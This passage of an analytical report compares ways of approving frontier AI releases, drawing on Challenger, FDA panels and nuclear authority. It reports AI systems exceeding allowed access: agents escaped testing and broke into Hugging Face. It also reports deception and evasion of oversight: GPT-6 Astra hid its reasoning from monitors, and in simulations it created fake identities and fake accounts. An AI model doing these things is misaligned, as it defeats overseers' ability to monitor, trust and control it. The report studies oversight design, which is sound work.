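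Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority to launch may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist. Her objections to requiring two signatures are strong if the rule covers every launch but weaker if it covers only first use, where an hour's delay does little harm and wrongly approving a launch could kill millions.

William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina propose taking land-based missiles off high alert, which would give the president more time to decide without involving anyone else. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart, that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whoever finished first might have an advantage.

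### The night before Challenger

Shuttle launches went through four levels of review. Contractors certified their own parts, and then project managers, the programme manager and the head of NASA's spaceflight office reviewed them in turn. Sah and Stiglitz modelled this kind of hierarchy, but their model leaves out the weakness that a higher level can judge only the problems that lower levels pass up to it.

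On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the space shuttle Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints. Their company recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the coldest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that evening's telephone conference from testimony.

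George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch but would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so in effect both organisations had to agree to a launch. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

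Lund later explained that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but that night its staff felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not do so with inconclusive data. A panel of any size that requires proof of danger before it stops will go ahead when the evidence is uncertain.

Thiokol's objections also did not reach more senior officials. When the Marshall managers phoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, they did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the commission that they had not known of the objections. Moore and Aldrich also did not know that, since July 1985, the Marshall managers had formally restricted launches because of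 O-ring damage and then waived the restriction six times in a row. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers disagreed openly and lost, although people often cite the disaster as a case of groupthink. The group was looking mainly at flights with damage, and someone pointed out that one of them had shown soot past a seal at 75 degrees, which seemed to rule out temperature as the cause. When the commission compared all earlier flights, it found heat damage on every launch below 61 degrees and on only four of the 21 warmer ones. A table of all the flights would probably have helped the engineers more than another reviewer.

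NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, says the commission mainly blamed poor communication and management at the centre, and that this view has dominated discussion since. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Over several years, she argued, engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage, studied it and accepted it, and each acceptance made the next instance look normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* uses her book to re-examine the conference.

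Part of the testimony to the Rogers Commission supports her. Marshall's booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight never flagged it. Boisjoly himself had written up the reasons it was safe to keep flying in ordinary conditions. The two explanations call for different remedies. Better reporting would have brought the engineers' objection to Moore, who might well have stopped the launch, but it would not have helped in the years when nearly everyone agreed that the damage was acceptable.

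The commission recommended that NASA record its flight reviews, control waivers more strictly, include the crew's commander or a representative in the final review, and set up a safety office independent of the shuttle programme. NASA created the office in 1986 and resumed flights in 1988. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to foam that broke off the fuel tank. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to accept the strikes.

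In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally opposed launching Discovery that summer because of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, which doesn't prove that he was right. But this time the objections reached the person who decided, and he had a plan that made a mistake less likely to be fatal.

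### Advisers who vote and officials who decide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks an advisory panel of outside experts to vote on a drug before the agency's leaders decide, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* explains.

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* reports a study of 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, in which the agency did as the committee recommended 78 percent of the time. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) covers 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched the vote 88 percent of the time, according to the summary in Wonder (2023). The studies cover different years and may count agreement differently, so the gap is weak evidence of a change.

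RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* reports that when the two disagreed, the FDA was more often the more cautious. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that in the first study the FDA was stricter than the committee after 23 percent of favourable votes and more lenient in 19 percent of cases. Approvals against a negative vote get more attention but are rare. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports only six from 2017 through 2022.

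These agreement rates cover only the drugs that officials chose to refer to an advisory committee. The division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to call a committee, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. The FDA referred 55 percent of the drugs it approved in 2010 and 6 percent in 2021. Agreement could rise because officials defer more to their advisers, or because they stop consulting them when they expect to disagree.

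Three disputed approvals show what can follow an override.

- **Eteplirsen (2016).** Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles and shortens their lives. The main trial of eteplirsen had 12 patients. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved it against the advice of both the committee and her own reviewers. The European regulator refused the drug in 2018, and its maker, Sarepta, had not finished the required follow-up trial by 2021, when it was due.
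- **Aducanumab (2021).** The FDA approved this Alzheimer's drug despite a nearly unanimous negative vote, as Maestro Database's *Unwanted advice* (2022) recounts. It relied on a programme that accepts early signs of benefit if the company runs a further trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then paid for the drug only for patients in trials. In 2024 its maker, Biogen, gave up the drug and ended the further trial, so the advisers' question about whether it works never got a clear answer.
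- **Elevidys (2023).** The committee narrowly favoured this gene therapy for Duchenne, by 8 votes to 6, but FDA reviewers opposed it. Peter Marks, who ran the centre responsible for it, approved it for some young children. A larger trial then missed its main goal, and in 2024 he overruled reviewers again to widen the approval. In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. That November the FDA limited the therapy to patients who can walk and added its strongest warning.

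In each of the two Duchenne cases, one official overruled the reviewers who had studied the data most closely. Part of the dispute was about values, since the reviewers judged whether the evidence showed a benefit, while Woodcock and Marks also had to weigh the harm of waiting. A boy who loses the ability to walk while a trial runs will not get it back, so delay could also do irreversible harm. Approving Elevidys was harder to reverse because doctors cannot remove it after the single infusion, whereas a conventional drug that proves useless at least stops doing harm when patients stop taking it.

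Overriding a panel can also turn out well. In 2019 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 8 to 5 to delay approval of selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The agency approved it anyway. A randomised trial later found that adding selinexor to standard treatment delayed the cancer's progression, and the FDA widened the approval in December 2020.

### Why cases cannot give rates

One well-documented case like these is enough to prove that a procedure can fail, and it can also show how. NASA's organisation chart gave no sign that an objection could disappear between the third and second levels of review, but the testimony shows how one did.

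We can learn much less from the cases about how often one person or a panel errs, because disasters leave better records than near misses or sound refusals. The B-59 commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years and left the incident out of their report to Moscow. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that conditions at sea might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes on more than one occasion. If a manager had postponed Challenger's launch, no commission would have investigated whether the decision was right.

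A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. On the night before the Challenger launch, one NASA manager pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch criteria. Even if each launch had a one in 20 chance of disaster, there would be a 29 percent chance of 24 successes in a row. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, but even if the chance had been 2 percent every year, there would be about a one in five chance of going 80 years without a strike. And since the president has had sole authority for nearly all of that time, the U.S. record includes no comparable period in which a second person had to agree.

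## Who approves the release of a frontier AI model today?

An American AI company decides for itself whether to release a frontier model at home, under a procedure that it wrote and can change. It needs no outside approval, whereas an American drug company needs government approval before it can sell a new drug.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their procedures. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still used its definition of the highest risk level when assessing a model in September 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The last column of the table covers cases in which Anthropic defends going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers' models already pose.

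| | OpenAI | Anthropic, ordinary case | Anthropic, relying on others' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, and usually outside ones | The same |
| Who must approve | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both of them, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What the board does | May reverse the decision | Hears of the decision afterwards | Must approve |
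| Who approves changes to the procedure | Chief executive or a designee | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's framework covers the risk of severe harm from three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

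At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the test results before a release. It judges how capable the model is and how much risk would remain after safeguards, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk, so OpenAI has a single decision-maker advised by a panel.

The group is less independent than the outside experts who advise the FDA. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and no majority or unanimous vote is required. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that the leadership can decide without it or before it finishes its work.

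For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to publish the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, although employees can ask for a summary. The votes of the FDA's advisers are public, so researchers could work out how often the agency departs from their advice. Outsiders cannot do the same for the Safety Advisory Group unless OpenAI publishes what the group recommended.

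The board can step in afterwards. Under the 2025 framework, its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Other accounts give the committee more power. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and Stokel-Walker wrote in 2026 that the committee can halt a release. If the committee objected to a release and the other directors did not, it would have to persuade them under the framework, but on Stokel-Walker's account it could stop the release on its own.

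Nothing in the framework makes a release wait for the board or its committee. Their power is therefore a later veto.

### Two approvals at Anthropic, and sometimes four

Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all the models the company has released and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak arguments and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors and which is separate from the ordinary shareholders.

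The chief executive and the officer must both approve, so either can presumably refuse, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The officer works for the company that the chief executive runs, so refusing may be harder in practice.

The stricter procedure applies when a decision to go ahead relies in major part on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that rivals' models already pose a danger and the company's own would add little to it. The board and the trust must then also approve the Risk Report, and any of the four can refuse. Anthropic has good reason to be strict here, because every developer can make the same argument about the others, and each release makes the next one easier to defend.

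But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is one of the two people whose decision the board would check, and so has a large say in whether the board checks it.

Anthropic releases some models between Risk Reports. If one of these is significantly more capable than any model it has publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks, and the officer must approve relevant release decisions. It is unclear whether the board and the trust would have to approve such a release if it relied on marginal risk.

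If another developer releases a dangerous system, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also disclose the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger. These conditions expose the decision to public criticism, but no one besides the usual decision-maker has to approve it.

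### When a judgment replaces a rule

The choice of approvers at Anthropic became more important in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) replaced an earlier commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

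Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well as they do. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The current policy leaves more to the judgment of the people who apply it than a fixed rule would, because they mostly have to weigh risks against benefits.

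Anthropic must have at least one independent organisation review a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. In November 2026, it announced in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

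The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each declare that a report leaves out too much. The outside reviewer receives the full report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment in public. The comments therefore normally arrive after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report, and the reviewer cannot block anything. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust see the report.

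The trust has gained some influence over this review. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave it the right to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewer. In July the company stopped showing the complete report to everyone with regular clearance. It must now show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with few omissions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth. The change protects secrets but means fewer employees can notice a mistake.

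### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made two contrasting release decisions in September 2026. Both followed a security failure that it disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). GPT-6 Astra, a model then in development, was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

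On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind this. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws, it succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws.

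OpenAI also explained why it thought the model was safe enough to release.

- **Misuse.** In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol.
- **Unauthorised actions.** OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and planted security systems nearby that they could attack as a shortcut. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

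OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) also contains contrary evidence. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appeared in this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Someone therefore had to weigh better behaviour against a weaker means of checking it. Good test results are less reassuring if a model is also better at concealing its reasoning. OpenAI replied that the evasion had appeared mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. It also staged the release, at first letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme for people who defend computer systems would follow.

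OpenAI did not name the person who approved the release or report the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation in either announcement. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That standard requires judgment, so two careful people could disagree about whether a refusal rate of 91.5 percent was enough.

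Under a stricter rule in the framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards at that level must achieve. OpenAI paused only part of its training and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the company concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and its September announcement gives no earlier date.

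### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back the next version. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception, and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

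The reports differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont describes a delay, but Ray writes that the company would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Neither identifies the person who decided. Jain spoke for OpenAI, but the framework gives the head of safety systems no authority to stop a release.

The case shows that researchers' objections reached somebody with the power to act on them, unlike those of the engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure itself works. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company under that much pressure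 might have held the model back whatever its rules were.

### The letter from dismissed safety staff

The Safety Advisory Group can review only what the people who test models tell it. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the way the company handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts.

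OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It called their conduct a breach of trust but, as Chan notes, gave no further details.

The three describe separate events. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, though he regarded that communication as his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for such investigations at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and says board members and senior executives knew about this work. Wang had access to an executive's email for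 recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company that tests dangerous systems needs to enforce confidentiality, and even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know the reasons. The letter is the main evidence that staff have become more cautious, and its signatories have an interest in the dispute. They did not claim that anyone had overruled the Safety Advisory Group or that either Astra decision was wrong.

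Their requests would affect later releases, though. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. They also ask it to set clear rules for working with outside organisations, and not to go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. The last request relates to the weakness that OpenAI reported in Astra. Korbak had been investigating the causes of that weakness.

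Staff at both companies have formal ways to object. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a possible violation under a separate policy, and commits the company to investigate. Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic's board gets a summary of reports every quarter, and the company promises to protect staff who make them from retaliation. These routes are for complaints that someone has broken the policy, so they would not necessarily help an employee who thinks the chief executive followed the policy but made a bad decision.

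### What governments can do

American officials can examine a model before its release only if the company lets them, because access under a June 2026 order is voluntary. State law adds duties to assess and disclose risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with one such law, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and summarises its safety commitments under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

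These legal duties start at a lower level of harm than OpenAI's own framework. They cover the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. OpenAI must document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and report serious incidents. If the risk is too high, it commits not to deploy the model without further safeguards. But OpenAI assesses the risk itself, and it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release.

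OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the official provider of its most capable models in the EU, and the subsidiary's own board of directors oversees their risks there. OpenAI does not explain what would happen if that board objected to a release the chief executive had approved.

The EU's own powers apply once a model is on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption puts testing before release outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model found to be dangerous after release, but not against one that escaped during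 testing, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

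## What do the findings imply for approving model releases?

No experiment has tested who should approve the release of a frontier AI model, so advice has to come from other fields. How far it applies depends on how closely decisions in those fields resemble a model release.

### How a release differs from the decisions researchers have studied

Most of the evidence on single decision-makers and panels comes from appeal courts, central banks and laboratory lotteries.

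| | Appeal court case | Interest-rate decision | Laboratory lottery | Model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone learn the right answer? | No | Partly, from later inflation figures | Players know the odds, but how much risk to take is a matter of taste | Only when a released model does visible harm |
| How often does the decision recur? | Tens of thousands of times a year | About eight times a year | Up to dozens of times in one session | A few times a year at each company, with a different model each time |
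| Do the members share evidence? | Yes, the case file | Mostly, the same data and forecasts | Yes | Mostly, the company's own tests |
| Does one answer benefit them? | Rarely | Rarely | Only through their own winnings | Yes, the company earns money from releases |
| Can they undo it? | Sometimes, through a rehearing | Yes, at the next meeting | No, but they can lose only a few dollars | Partly, and only if the company hosts the model |

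The arithmetic of combining judgments applies to release panels too, because it depends only on how often reviewers err and how often they err together. Groups of students and groups of board members both talked mostly about what everyone already knew, so a release panel probably would too. The size of the effects may not carry over, though. Five students ran a simulated economy about 3.5 percent better than one did, which is weak evidence of how much five safety experts would gain over one.

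A company also can't learn much about its reviewers from the few models it releases each year. Each new model is more capable than the last, so a good record may not hold. The company could learn faster by giving reviewers the test files of older models whose problems have since come to light, with the model names removed. It could then measure how often each reviewer misses a problem and how often two reviewers miss the same one.

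Conflict of interest is the largest difference between approving model releases and the decisions of judges and central bankers. They are paid the same whichever way they decide, while an AI company's income depends on having competitive models to sell. The closest earlier case is the Challenger launch, where a contractor withdrew its objection the night before, after its customer made its displeasure clear.

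### What a company can take back

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it hosted on its own and its partners' servers. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

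The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) logged his own requests to Fable 5 and recorded a failure at 9:59 that evening. A company can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide in under five hours, which nobody can do with published weights.

Withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to write harmful code in those three days would still have had the code. The harm a bad release does before the company withdraws it depends mainly on how soon someone notices the problem, which can take far longer than five hours. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a United Nations panel's findings on the OpenAI agents that escaped from a testing environment. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May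 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

Those agents did their damage before any release, so a panel that only approved releases would have had nothing to vote on. If a company wants its panel to guard against such cases, the panel also has to approve the riskiest tests and internal uses.

### Four designs with the same reviewers

The three-reviewer example allows a rough comparison of four designs. As before, each reviewer approves 20 percent of unsafe models and blocks 10 percent of safe ones, reviewers err independently, and 50 models in every 1,000 are unsafe. A false rejection counts as a loss of 1. In the last row, an outside panel of three reviews each model the executive has approved and can veto its release by majority vote.

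| Design | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked | Loss per 1,000 if a false approval costs 10 | Loss if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executive who ignores the advisers | 20% | 10% | 195 | 1,095 |
| One executive who always follows a majority of three advisers | 10.4% | 2.8% | 79 | 547 |
| Two officers who must both agree | 4% | 19% | 201 | 381 |
| Majority committee of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 79 | 547 |
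| One executive, then an outside panel with a veto | 2.1% | 12.5% | 129 | 223 |

Two officers do better than a majority committee when a false approval is more than about 48 times as harmful as a false rejection. The executive and outside panel together make fewer errors of both kinds than the two officers, but this arrangement needs four reviewers instead of two.

An executive with an advisory panel is the hardest design to judge, because the result depends on when she overrules the advisers. If she approves a model whenever either she or a majority of them finds it safe, she approves 28.3 percent of unsafe models, more than she would without advisers. If she approves a model only when she and the majority both find it safe, she approves 2.1 percent of unsafe models. When the US drug regulator has departed from its advisers, it has more often been stricter than they were. An executive whose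 company needs the revenue would be more likely to err toward approval.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *AI Safety Index* advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. But this would also stop a chief executive from holding back a model that the group had passed. A better rule would let the executive overrule the group to delay a release but not to approve one. That rule gives the 2.1 percent figure in the example.

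### When every reviewer wants the release

Commercial pressure changes these figures because it affects everyone in the company at once. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some sources of this pressure. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, and some users then promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson concludes that no private company should make the decision alone.

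Let p be a reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model. A majority of three approves it with probability

3p² − 2p³.

Condorcet's theorem implies that a panel of independent members deciding by majority is more likely than a single member to approve an unsafe model once each member's chance of doing so, p, is above one half. The table shows the effect of pressure that raises p from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.6. In the last row, the pressure affects only the executive, and the outside reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model stays at 20 percent.

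| Who must approve | No pressure (p = 0.2) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One executive | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Majority of three insiders | 10.4% | 50% | 64.8% |
| Two insiders, both | 4% | 25% | 36% |
| Three insiders, all | 0.8% | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| One executive and one outside reviewer, both | 4% | 10% | 12% |

If each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of approving an unsafe model, the majority committee does no better than one person, and at 60 percent it does worse. Requiring everyone to agree before approval still helps, since each extra reviewer is another chance to catch the problem. But at 60 percent, three pressured insiders who must all agree approve 21.6 percent of unsafe models, slightly more than the 20 percent that one outsider free of the pressure would approve alone.

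Nobody has measured how much commercial pressure changes a safety reviewer's judgment, so the 0.5 and 0.6 are assumptions. Pressure would also make reviewers less likely to block safe models, and a company never sees the harm that a cautious panel prevented, so its managers may think the weakened panel is an improvement.

The calculation supports choosing some reviewers whom the executive did not appoint and cannot dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the checker and who pays the checker's pension. They cite NASA, which requires a separate team with its own managers and budget to check software that astronauts' lives depend on. Their counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking itself. Two crashes killed 346 people.

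AI companies have put little of this in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover policies written by late 2025, and companies may do more or less in practice.

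### One report and many readers

Reviewers who are under no pressure can still all make the same mistake if they read the same evaluation report, as jurors can when their shared evidence is misleading.

Suppose the company's tests fail to reveal the danger in 10 percent of unsafe models. In those cases, each reviewer approves the model 90 percent of the time. In the rest, each approves it 20 percent of the time, as before. Three reviewers who must all agree then approve

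0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 8.0 percent

of unsafe models, ten times the 0.8 percent that they would approve if the tests never missed the danger. Adding two more reviewers and keeping the unanimity rule lowers this to 5.9 percent, but the panel then blocks 41 percent of safe models instead of 27. A second set of tests does much more. If another team designs its own tests, which also miss 10 percent but independently of the company's, both miss the danger in only 1 percent of unsafe models. The original three reviewers then approve 1.5 percent. If the second tests raise no false alarms, the panel blocks no more safe models than before.

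A second team testing the same model can reach a different result, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests, published with the model in early September, found that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. On 28 September, Jackson reports, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, and the two teams used different tests, so both results may be right. A release panel that had seen both would have had more to debate, but the institute published its report 25 days after the release.

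Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, for each new model, a company publish how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope it had fixed in advance. They want to know whether a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the serious problems found in the last one, which they call review debt. They don't claim that a review must take any particular share of the building time. The company would also publish beforehand what must be finished before the next step, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results.

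Reviewers should also write down their evidence and verdicts before they meet, for the reasons shown in the hidden-profile experiments. The written record can also be used to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this count is a better measure of control than the number of releases stopped. They also warn that a company can log a challenge after deciding, so that the file shows dissent that could not have changed the decision.

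### Stricter rules for approving than for stopping

A panel should need strong agreement to approve a model release, but any one of a few people should be able to suspend it, because a mistaken suspension is usually easier to correct than a mistaken approval. If suspending a safe model for two weeks does 1 unit of harm and leaving an unsafe one available does 100, suspending is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is unsafe is above about 1 percent.

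If any one person can suspend a model, the most worried person decides for everyone, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. When each of three people can suspend a model, they stop 99.2 percent of unsafe models but also 27.1 percent of safe ones. Suspensions therefore need to be short unless others confirm them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal.

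The June withdrawal was an outside veto without those protections. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restriction by letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior official told Congress that the department had evaluated the risks, but that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not publish the order.

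The veto may have been a false alarm. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. These events are also consistent with a real weakness that the company then fixed, and without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

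Anthropic's draft bill goes to the other extreme. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes the text the company was circulating among lawmakers in October. Only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. A suspension would require an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

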